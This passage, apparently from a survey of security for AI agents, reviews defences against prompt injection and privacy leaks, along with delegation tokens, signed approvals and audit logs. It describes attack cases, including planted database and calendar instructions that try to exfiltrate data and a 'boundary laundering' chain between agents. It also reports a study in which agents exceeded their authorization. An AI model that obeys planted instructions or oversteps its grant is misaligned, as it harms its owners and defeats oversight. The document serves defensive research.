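Prudentia extends FIDES. It gives the planning model information about the labels and policies, so the model can look for a permitted approach before a check blocks an action. It can also prompt the owner to vouch for a document. If an email lists ten tasks, the owner approves the email once instead of approving ten actions.

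That saves effort but makes a mistake more serious, because an owner who overlooks a planted eleventh job has approved it too. The researchers used no real people and assumed a person would approve the honest actions and stop the harmful ones, so the results measure how often the agent would have to ask but not how well people would answer.

### How much work still gets done?

Newer models cope better with these restrictions but still lose some ability. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, in which a central agent divides professional tasks among four specialised agents. CaMeL reduced task success by 21.6 points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The researchers set no security policies, so separating planning from reading caused the whole loss. Policies would probably have increased it.

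Running without policies also leaves gaps. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports a rerun of CaMeL with policies off, in which 138 of 141 attacks of one type succeeded against the model MiMo-v2.5. With policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack, but task completion fell sharply. In two other runs, the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a loop that could carry out an instruction for any of the agent's tools, so the attacker didn't need to add a step to the plan.

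Kravchenko and colleagues report a much smaller loss. When their agent must read untrusted text, it can start a temporary helper that reads the text and returns only a form with fixed fields, such as a ticket number and a severity level. The host then discards the helper's conversation, so the main agent's context stays clean. If the host blocks a call, it also lists the steps that could make the call acceptable, such as getting a missing approval.

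APPA was tested on Bench-Corp, a set of 20 corporate scenarios. In one, a single tool reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outsider. A check of the agent's current label would allow the call, because the agent hasn't read the ledger yet. APPA instead calculates the label that the call would produce, and blocks the call before it runs.

| System | Tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
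| APPA | 87–91% | 0% |
| APPA and FIDES with permissive settings | 90–92.5% | 30–39.5% |
| Two FIDES setups | 36–46% | 26–35% |

The ranges cover GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The results don't show that APPA is generally better than FIDES, because Kravchenko and colleagues configured FIDES themselves, with policies that left out rules the scenarios tested, such as the exact recipient and the required order of steps. They also repeated the same 20 scenarios many times. On AgentThreatBench, a benchmark of 24 tasks from another source, APPA again let no attack through but completed only 64% to 77% of tasks.

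The ways to recover from a block greatly affected how many Bench-Corp tasks Luna completed. It completed only 56.5% without the temporary helpers and 35.0% without the suggested steps. A system that only refuses would have been just as secure but much less useful.

The two designs also differ in how many tokens they use. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts both CaMeL and FIDES to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The token overhead was 1.88× for the CaMeL version and 29.6× for the FIDES version, which sends the planner the full history at every step. Extra checks raised the CaMeL version's total overhead to 6.57×, but an attack using manipulated pixels still deceived the models that read the screen.

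### When one protected agent instructs another

Protecting each agent separately doesn't protect a team of agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system from a database agent, a coordinator and a notification agent, each running CaMeL with GPT-5.2. The user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague named Julie on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to send the data to an outside email address.

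The database agent and the coordinator kept to their plans. The coordinator then put the summary, including the planted line, into its instruction to the notification agent. That agent's planning model treated the whole instruction as its user's request and added the outside email to its plan. The researchers call this boundary laundering. They prove that, under mild assumptions, any system whose agents call one another as tools has some task with this weakness if one of its tools returns untrusted data.

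Multi-CaMeL, an extension of CaMeL, splits each message into a trusted instruction and a separate set of values that the receiving planner can't read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool result. Across five models with 949 attacked runs each, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of runs without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. Multi-CaMeL reduced task success on AssetOpsBench by a further 3.2 points on average.

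The 0.2% is about nine runs, and GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any defence. The demonstration and the proof are therefore stronger evidence for the extension than the change in the average.

Multi-CaMeL could cover all the agents that Ana's company runs, but it can't make Carla's company keep the labels. Ana's host has to treat everything from Carla's agent as untrusted and check all outgoing data before it leaves, because labels can't restrict what Carla does with it afterwards.

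### Task-graph contextual integrity

Reader sets require someone to decide in advance who may know each fact. *Judging Before Propagation* (Wu, Delattre and Cao, 2026) instead uses a language model to judge whether each disclosure suits its setting, in the sense of Nissenbaum's contextual integrity. The method also takes into account where the fact will go next.

The system first draws the planned work as a graph, with agents as points and expected messages as arrows. When an agent requests something from memory, the system splits the result into separate facts. For each fact, it follows the arrows to every agent the fact could reach. The judge then considers each transfer, taking into account the recipient's task and what the recipient has already received:

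release allowed = (transfer 1 is suitable) AND (transfer 2 is suitable) AND … for every transfer on the route

Suppose Ana's ceiling is due to pass from memory to her agent, then to Ben's agent, and then to Dina's, which arranges delivery. In Full-Scope mode, the system withholds the ceiling from everyone because Dina shouldn't have it. In Auto-Region mode, the system lets the ceiling reach Ben's agent, but a filter removes it from messages to Dina's agent. The record of earlier disclosures helps with facts that are harmless alone but revealing in combination. If Dina already knows that 10 units are coming, the judge can withhold the order's value, because she could use both numbers to work out the price.

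Wu and colleagues tested the method on their own MAPLE-Bench, which has 144 cases from healthcare, finance, personnel work and everyday life. In each case, the attacker controls one or two of the four agents, and the task needs seven of the 30 facts in memory. The next table gives averages per run, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the agents and GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge.

| Protection | Improper disclosures | Improper facts seen by the attacker's agents | Correct answers |
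|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.84 | 2.90 | 81.0% |
| Judge the release from memory only | 10.47 | 1.58 | 83.3% |
| Judge each transfer as it happens | 6.11 | 0.99 | 80.7% |
| Auto-Region | 1.49 | 0.35 | 80.0% |
| Full-Scope | 0.62 | 0.16 | 77.9% |

Looking ahead prevented far more disclosures than judging each transfer separately, and it reduced correct answers only slightly. The judge used about 133,000 extra tokens per run in Auto-Region mode and 145,000 in Full-Scope mode. But the result depends on the models. When Haiku was both agent and judge, Full-Scope mode lowered correct answers from 81.0% to 62.2%.

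The method assumes that the graph stays fixed during the task, so an agent can't consult a new colleague halfway through. It also doesn't cover hidden codes in permitted messages. A model makes the decisions that the host enforces, so the protection depends on how well that model judges.

### PrivacyFlow

Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacyFlow*, also use a model to judge disclosures, but in an agent that serves one person. Before the agent acts, the system works through five stages:

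1. It rates how sensitive the requested information is and notes any move between settings, such as from a family email to a public post.
2. It plans the task, listing the facts that each step would share, where they came from, and what each recipient already knows.
3. It considers what each recipient could infer by adding the new facts to the old ones.
4. It checks each disclosure against the purpose for which someone originally shared the information.
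5. It approves the plan, blocks it or asks the user. It can also revise the plan by leaving out a fact, making it vaguer or masking part of it.

A separate model then carries out the approved plan. In a pilot, an agenda that mentioned deviations from a procedure and planned remedies let a manager infer that a confidential audit was under way. The third stage checks for such leaks, which a search for secret words would miss.

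The researchers' PrivacyBench contains 986 sequences of four to eight tasks involving email, calendars and notes. Each sensitive fact has a list of the people who may know it, which the agent can't see. Each cell in the table gives the result without PrivacyFlow, then with it.

| Model | Sequences without a detected leak | Average task score | No leak and every task fully completed |
|---|---|---|---|
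| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.9% → 75.1% | 0.970 → 0.942 | 46.1% → 54.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.6% → 81.7% | 0.846 → 0.759 | 21.1% → 21.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.3% → 75.3% | 0.922 → 0.766 | 26.8% → 19.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.8% → 68.8% | 0.964 → 0.909 | 32.9% → 42.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 14.6% → 69.8% | 0.902 → 0.716 | 9.5% → 12.4% |
| Kimi K2 | 13.0% → 58.8% | 0.892 → 0.780 | 7.7% → 15.4% |

With PrivacyFlow, leaks fell for every model, but the share of sequences that both protected privacy and finished the work improved much less, and for GPT-5.4 it fell. Many tasks also failed with no gain in privacy. Gemini 3.8 Flash failed 240 tasks that it had completed without PrivacyFlow, and in 201 of them it leaked nothing with or without PrivacyFlow.

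PrivacyFlow took 3.9 times as long and used 2.9 times as many tokens with Gemini 3.8 Flash. It can also burden the user with decisions. With GPT-5.4, 89.4% of tasks required one, compared with 3.1% with Gemini 3.8 Flash. A language model played the user and accepted most proposals, so it is unknown how real people would respond.

Staab and colleagues show that careful planning reduces accidental leaks, but this is weaker protection than a label check. The model that carries out the plan receives the list of approved facts only as guidance, and no program stops it from sending others. A deceived agent could therefore ignore the plan, and the main test did not include an attacker.

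### Harm that passes every check

Data can be correctly labelled and still be false. The host would correctly mark Carla's false market price of 890 as untrusted, and a strict trusted-action check would then stop the order. But the check would also stop an honest order at 820, because that price comes from Carla too. If Ana exempts prices from the check so that her agent can still buy, the false price passes. APPA's fixed forms have the same weakness, because a deceived helper can enter a false value of the permitted type.

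Labels and policies can also be wrong. If someone wrongly adds Carla to the readers of the folder that holds the ceiling, the host will follow that policy and deliver the ceiling to her. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, notes that CaMeL assumes correct policies and a trusted request. In the FIDES tests, Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, but a company has to label its data without knowing where an attacker will write.

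An agent can reveal information without sending any forbidden value. FIDES tracks the data in each message but not everything an observer could infer from the order or timing of the agent's actions. Suppose Ana's agent answers at once when Carla asks for less than 900 but pauses to consult Ana when Carla asks for more. Carla can learn the limit from the pauses, even though every message passes the reader check.

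Actions that are each permitted can also cause harm in combination. *CaMeLoT* (2026) points out that CaMeL checks each tool call as it occurs and has no general way to state a requirement about a whole run. CaMeL could allow two messages to Dina that reveal the unit price only when read together. Checking single calls also can't ensure that a required action eventually happens, such as Ana's agent cancelling a reservation when the deal falls through.

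The hardest cases arise when the owner asks the agent to obey a document. If Ana tells her agent to pay a bill as the attached file directs, and an attacker has changed the account number in the file, the agent carries out the attack by following her instructions. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that the few attacks that still succeed against four independently designed systems either are of this kind or only change the text of an answer, and it treats them as a limit of information-flow control in general. Labels can show that the account number came from the file, but not whether it belongs to the company Ana meant to pay.

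## How can delegation and approval be made checkable?

Labels can show that a price came from Carla, but an order also requires proof that someone authorized it. Ana's purchasing system has to check which agent is calling, whom it is acting for, what it is allowed to do, and whether Ben approved the order's exact terms.

### Three ways to log in

An agent can log in as its owner, use a service account (an account that belongs to a program), or use its own identity with limited powers delegated by a named person.

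| How the agent logs in | What the purchasing system records | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| As Ana | Ana placed the order | Planted text can lead the agent to use any power Ana has |
| With a service account that all the company's agents share | The purchasing service placed the order | Dina can ask for an order that only Ana may place, and the system can't tell who asked |
| As Ana's agent, with limited powers from Ana | Ana's agent placed the order for Ana under a particular grant | Planted text can lead the agent to misuse the powers in the grant |

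An agent that logs in as its owner can cause harm even without an attacker. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical agent that uses a physician's login on a medical portal. The portal treats the agent as the physician and opens every record, including a video that the text-only agent can't process. The agent bases its diagnosis on the text alone and adds a standard caveat, which the physician overlooks. If the login had identified the agent and its limits, the portal could have prompted a person to review the video.

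*Overlaying Governance* (2026) suggests letting an assistant inherit an employee's rights to documents, so that the company doesn't have to write its access rules twice. The assistant can still have its own identity, but inheriting all of Ana's rights would usually give it more access than it needs for a single purchase.

### A credential for one task

Many websites already use OAuth, a standard that lets a person give one service limited access to another without sharing a password. South and colleagues extend it, together with the related login standard OpenID Connect, to agents:

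1. Ana logs in to her company's identity service, which issues a token that identifies her.
2. She registers her agent, which gets its own identity token. This token can also describe the agent's abilities and limits.
3. She signs a delegation token. It refers to the other two tokens and states what the agent may do, when the permission expires, and where a service can check whether she has withdrawn it.
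4. The agent presents the tokens to the purchasing system, which verifies them before it grants access.

The purchasing system needs a token meant for it. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), the internet standard RFC 8693, defines how a program trades one token for another, for either delegation or impersonation. With delegation, the new token identifies Ana and, in a separate field, the agent acting for her. With impersonation, that field is missing, and the token looks exactly like one Ana obtained herself, as the unofficial guide Token Protocol Explorer explains. A company that chooses impersonation therefore gets the records in the first row of the table above, even if its agents have their own identities.

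For the purchase, the credential could contain these fields:

| Field | Value | What the purchasing system rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The company's authorization server | A token from any other issuer |
| Owner | Ana | An order on someone else's account |
| Agent | Ana's purchasing agent | The same token from another agent |
| Permitted action | Read delivery dates; place one order with Carla for up to 8,200 | An order for 8,900 |
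| Recipient | The purchasing system | A token meant for another service |
| Expiry | Friday, 5 p.m. | An order on Monday |
| Passing on | One helper, to read delivery dates | An order from the helper |

To reject a token presented by the wrong agent, the system can require the caller to prove that it holds the secret key of the agent named in the token. Checking the name alone isn't enough, because a thief could present a copied token.

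When Ana's agent starts a helper, the helper's powers should be the overlap of everything that limits them:

helper's powers = Ana's powers ∩ company policy ∩ agent's grant ∩ limits set at the handover

OAuth's token exchange doesn't guarantee this narrowing of permissions. Some types of token do, because each holder can add restrictions but can't remove any. These tokens build on Hardy's idea of the capability.

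*AgentCap* (2026) applies the idea to tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Its wrapper requests a signed capability for each proposed call, and a gateway forwards the call only if the capability covers it. A helper can't exceed the powers of the agent that started it or reuse powers from another session. In the developers' tests with GPT-5.4, no attack succeeded on AgentDojo or on InjecAgent, another prompt-injection benchmark. The AgentDojo result is weak evidence for the design, because even the older GPT-5.2 resisted nearly all planted instructions there without any added defence. The developers also report that, in separate scenarios, AgentCap blocked every unauthorised action and allowed every legitimate one.

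Someone still has to turn Ana's wishes into such fields. South and colleagues suggest that she describe the limits in ordinary language, have a model translate them into exact rules, and review the result. This works best for resources, such as a list of folders the agent may open, because tasks are harder to define. For example, "Buy from Carla if the price is fair" doesn't translate into a rule unless Ana says what counts as fair.

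### What current standards cover

Surapani and colleagues recorded the state of the main documents on 16 August 2026:

| Document | Status | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth token exchange and Rich Authorization Requests | Published standards | Tokens for acting on someone's behalf; structured details of a transaction |
| OAuth 2.1 | Draft from a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), March 2026 | Stricter rules for using OAuth |
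| AI Agent Authentication and Authorization | Draft that individuals submitted to the IETF, July 2026; no working group had adopted it | Agent identity, delegation and audit in one document |
| MCP authorization rules | Project specification, revised 28 July 2026 | Rules for the connection between an agent's software and a tool server |
| Concept paper from a centre at the US standards agency NIST | Concept paper, 2026; not a standard | Names gaps in agent authentication, governance and tamper-resistant logging |

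The new MCP rules address a confused-deputy problem. Suppose Ana's agent uses one connector to Carla's catalogue and another to the purchasing system. Client software must now state which server a token is for, so a token for Carla's catalogue should fail at the purchasing system. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the client must also check the issuer's identity when a response includes it, and can't reuse its credentials with a different issuer. Dissanayaka says in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (2026) that the revision turned lessons from earlier confused-deputy failures into requirements.

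MCP also lets an agent start with few permissions and request more when a task needs them. This feature predates the July revision and appears in the previous November's change list (Model Context Protocol, 2025). All these rules cover only the connection between one client and one server, so they don't narrow a helper's powers or carry Ana's name and purpose through a chain of agents.

McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, notes that existing specifications also have no uniform way to record who acted for whom. His individual IETF draft assigns separate fields to the registered software, the person who gave permission, and the agent using that permission. The draft's first version was due to expire on 1 November 2026.

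Surapani and colleagues compared three designs against seven requirements. The designs were a tool server that uses MCP with OAuth 2.1, Amazon's Bedrock Agents platform, and an invented case in which agents from two companies share no login service, policies or logs, much like Ana's and Carla's agents.

| Requirement | MCP with OAuth 2.1 | Bedrock Agents | Agents of two companies |
|---|---|---|---|
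| Tracing a call to its source | Partial | Substantial | None |
| Explicit delegation | Substantial | Partial | None |
| Narrower powers at each handover | None | None | None |
| Limits on combining information | None | None | None |
| Expiry and withdrawal | Substantial | Substantial | None |
| A check before each call | Substantial | Substantial | None |
| Tamper-resistant audit | Partial | Substantial | None |

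The ratings are judgements based on documentation, not tests, and some are generous. Bedrock is rated "substantial" for tracing because every call can be traced to a service role, but the record doesn't identify the person the agent was serving. This is the second kind of login in the first table.

None of the designs limits what an agent can work out from several permitted reads, so under any of them Dina could collect the number of units and the value of the order in separate answers. In the two-company case, better credentials inside Ana's company aren't enough, because Carla's company has to be able to verify them.

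### Prompt injection as a bypass of authorization

Surapani and colleagues argue that prompt injection is a failure of authorization as well as of language understanding. An agent may have permission to read a message but not to follow instructions in it. If it follows an instruction that an attacker planted there, it becomes a confused deputy, acting for the attacker with its owner's authority.

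In one example, a user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a request to email the user's salary details to an outside address. The deceived agent tries to look up the salary, but the system refuses because the user's request gave the agent permission only to read the calendar. The agent then tries to send an email, and the system refuses for the same reason. The system can block both actions without detecting that the planted line is an attack.

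The result depends on where the check takes place:

- A check inside the agent's software can see the user's task and where the request came from, but a helper that calls the email service directly can get around it.
- A check at the email service stops every route, but may see only a valid token and an outside recipient. It must then block all such emails or allow this one.

Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend both. They treat training the model as a useful first filter that can't replace either. The calendar case is a worked example, not an experiment, and it assumes the system has correctly translated "summarise this week's meetings" into permission to read one calendar for one week.

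The argument works best for actions outside the agent's task. If Ana's agent may already order from Carla for up to 8,200, Carla's price list can lead it to pay the maximum without any new authority. The credential would allow the order, but it can't show that Ben approved it. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the similar case of an agent permitted to issue refunds up to a set amount. A normal permission check can't determine whether a particular refund within that limit also needs a manager's decision.

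### An approval for exact terms

Suppose Ben approves 10 units from Carla at 820 each, until Friday. His approval system puts the terms in a fixed format and computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any of the terms change:

fingerprint = H(buyer, seller, item, quantity, unit price, total, expiry, approval number)

Ben signs the fingerprint with his key. When Ana's agent places the order, the purchasing tool takes the terms from the order itself, adds the expiry and number from the approval, and recomputes the fingerprint. It then checks that the two fingerprints match, that the signature is Ben's, that Ben may approve this spending, that the approval hasn't expired, and that nobody has used it before.

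| Order | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 10 units from Carla at 820, on Thursday | Accepted | All terms match |
| 10 units from Carla at 890, on Thursday | Rejected | The price and total differ |
| 10 units from another seller at 820, on Thursday | Rejected | The seller differs |
| 10 units from Carla at 820, on Monday | Rejected | The approval has expired |
| The accepted order again, on Thursday | Rejected | The approval has been used |

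The agent can be completely deceived and still fail to place the order at 890, but only if the tool calculates the terms itself. If the tool accepted the agent's statement that the order matched the approval, that statement could be wrong too.

An exact match would also reject a better price of 810. Ben could instead sign a limit of 820, and the tool would compare the fields one by one. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) similarly distinguishes terms that must stay fixed from terms an agent may refine.

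Payment companies already have designs for checkable approval. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which a user's signed authorization includes a hash of the transaction. It also cites work that extends the protocol so that each authorization works only once, which prevents replay. The paper's own design reserves money against both a per-order limit and a total limit before it releases a permission. Without the reservation, two simultaneous orders of 8,200 could each pass a check against the same 10,000 budget.

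*When Approval Becomes Execution* (2026) reports that, in 23 runs on simulated office services, a protected document service treated possession of an approval token as enough to authorize an action. The service didn't fully check who had requested and approved the action, which document and recipient it covered, or what it was for. The runs demonstrate the flaw in that set-up but don't measure how common it is in real offices.

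Even a correct check offers no protection if the agent can bypass it. *From Intent to Execution Grant* points out that neither a decision to allow an action nor a valid credential proves that the action depended on it. If Ana's agent can also order through Carla's website with a stored company card, it can still place an order that the purchasing tool refused.

Ben's signed approval proves which terms his key signed, but not that the information he saw was true. If he approved 890 because he believed the planted market price, the signature is valid and the fingerprints match, but the company still overpays.

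### Permitted steps with an unwanted result

*The Authorization-Execution Gap Is a Major Safety and Security Problem* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines the difference between what a person means to authorize and what an agent does. In its example, Alice asks for an economy flight from New York to Boston tomorrow morning for under $250. One agent chooses an 8 a.m. departure, and another finds an economy ticket at $235. A booking service adds $28 in taxes and seat fees, checks that the seat is available and the payment works, and charges her $263. Each part does its own job, but none compares the final charge with her limit.

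They trace such gaps to three sources, which can also combine:

- **Incomplete instructions.** Alice didn't say whether $250 included fees, or what to do if no flight qualified.
- **Outside content treated as an instruction.** The agent might take a website's "recommended upgrade" to business class as Alice's preference.
- **Lost conditions.** Each agent passes on only part of the request, as in the $263 booking.

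The same excessive charge could come from any of these causes, and the remedies differ. A filter for planted text wouldn't have prevented the $263 charge. Wu and colleagues propose five checks during the work. The system should ask about missing conditions before it starts, separate the owner's words from outside content, compare each action with the permitted scope, record the source of anything it saves, and check the combined result at each handover.

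In the purchase, Carla might keep the unit price at 820 but add 300 for delivery, raising the total from 8,200 to 8,500. Checking only the unit price would miss the change, but checking the final total would catch it. Wu and colleagues present a position paper, not a tested system, and they assume that the software making the checks is trustworthy.

Some evidence suggests that ordinary work can lead agents to exceed their authority. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) compared paired scenarios and found that agents exceeded their permission more often under harmless everyday pressures than under malicious injections. The difference was statistically significant for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two agent frameworks. For GLM 5.3 and a third framework, the difference was in the same direction but smaller, and could be due to chance. The result depends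 on how strong the chosen pressures and injections were, so it doesn't show which problem is more common at work.

Agents that asked the owner before finishing exceeded their permission less often. This correlation does not show that asking made the difference, because more cautious agents may both ask more and stay within bounds for other reasons.

### What the approver sees

Asking Ben helps only if he can tell what he is approving. Surapani and colleagues criticise prompts such as "Allow this action?" because they don't show what authority the person is delegating. Claude in Chrome's requests had the same fault in Choi and colleagues' tests.

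A better request would show Ben the seller, quantity, unit price, total and the sources that influenced the price. He would see that the price of 890 comes from a file someone added yesterday, while past invoices show 820. He should also be able to approve once, change the terms or refuse. The purchasing system should produce this summary from the actual order, because a deceived agent could write a reassuring but false one.

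Too many requests make even a good summary less useful. South and colleagues warn of prompt fatigue, in which people grant permission without properly reviewing the request. Suppose Ben gets 50 requests a day and one in 1,000 is harmful. He would see a harmful request about once every 20 working days, after nearly 1,000 harmless ones.

The studies in this area give little evidence of how often people make the wrong decision. For example, neither Kolluri and colleagues nor Staab and colleagues tested their systems with real users. Surapani and colleagues consider the right number of prompts an open research question. A low number of approval requests therefore measures convenience and doesn't show that people answer the remaining requests correctly.

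Matching the check to the risk can reduce the burden. Surapani and colleagues would let agents do low-risk reading with narrow permissions and a log, have the server check medium-risk actions, and ask the owner again before payments, deletions, external messages and changes to permissions. Ana would get no prompts while her agent compares price lists and one before it places the order. This scheme suits bargaining less well, because every offer to Carla is an external message. Ana would need to approve a range of offers in advance or answer a prompt in every round.

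### Audit records

After a bad purchase, Ana's company needs to know who asked for the order, which agents handled it, what powers they had, which sources influenced the price, and what Ben approved. In a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and the company Strata, only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person across all their systems. Surapani and colleagues, who cite the survey, caution that its sample may not be representative.

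An attacker who controls an agent may try to delete the evidence. To make this harder, the log can include the fingerprint of the previous entry in each new one:

fingerprint of entry n = H(entry n, fingerprint of entry n − 1)

If someone changes an old entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. An attacker who controls the whole log could recompute the fingerprints from that entry onward, so the company should also keep recent fingerprints somewhere the attacker can't write. A complete log also creates a privacy risk. It may contain Ana's ceiling and Ben's hospital appointment, so the company has to limit who can read the log and how long it is kept.

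Records help assign responsibility, but they don't stop an order. The log could show that Ben approved 890 after seeing a planted file, but by then Carla may have the money. *From Intent to Execution Grant* and similar designs act before the order. A log can only help prevent later mistakes, and only if someone reads it and changes something. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) proposes that security teams open a lasting record for each gap between what a coding agent is supposed to do and what it can do. The record has an owner, links to evidence from actual runs, and stays open until the team fixes the gap or accepts the risk.

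Surapani and colleagues distinguish proof that someone's key signed a permission from proof that the person understood and intended what followed. Cryptography can provide only the first, even if the log is perfect. If Ana signs a broad request to get the parts by Friday, her signature doesn't prove that she meant to accept a 300 delivery fee. The evidence is weaker still when two companies are involved, because Ana's and Carla's companies keep separate logs and neither can automatically match its entries with the other's.
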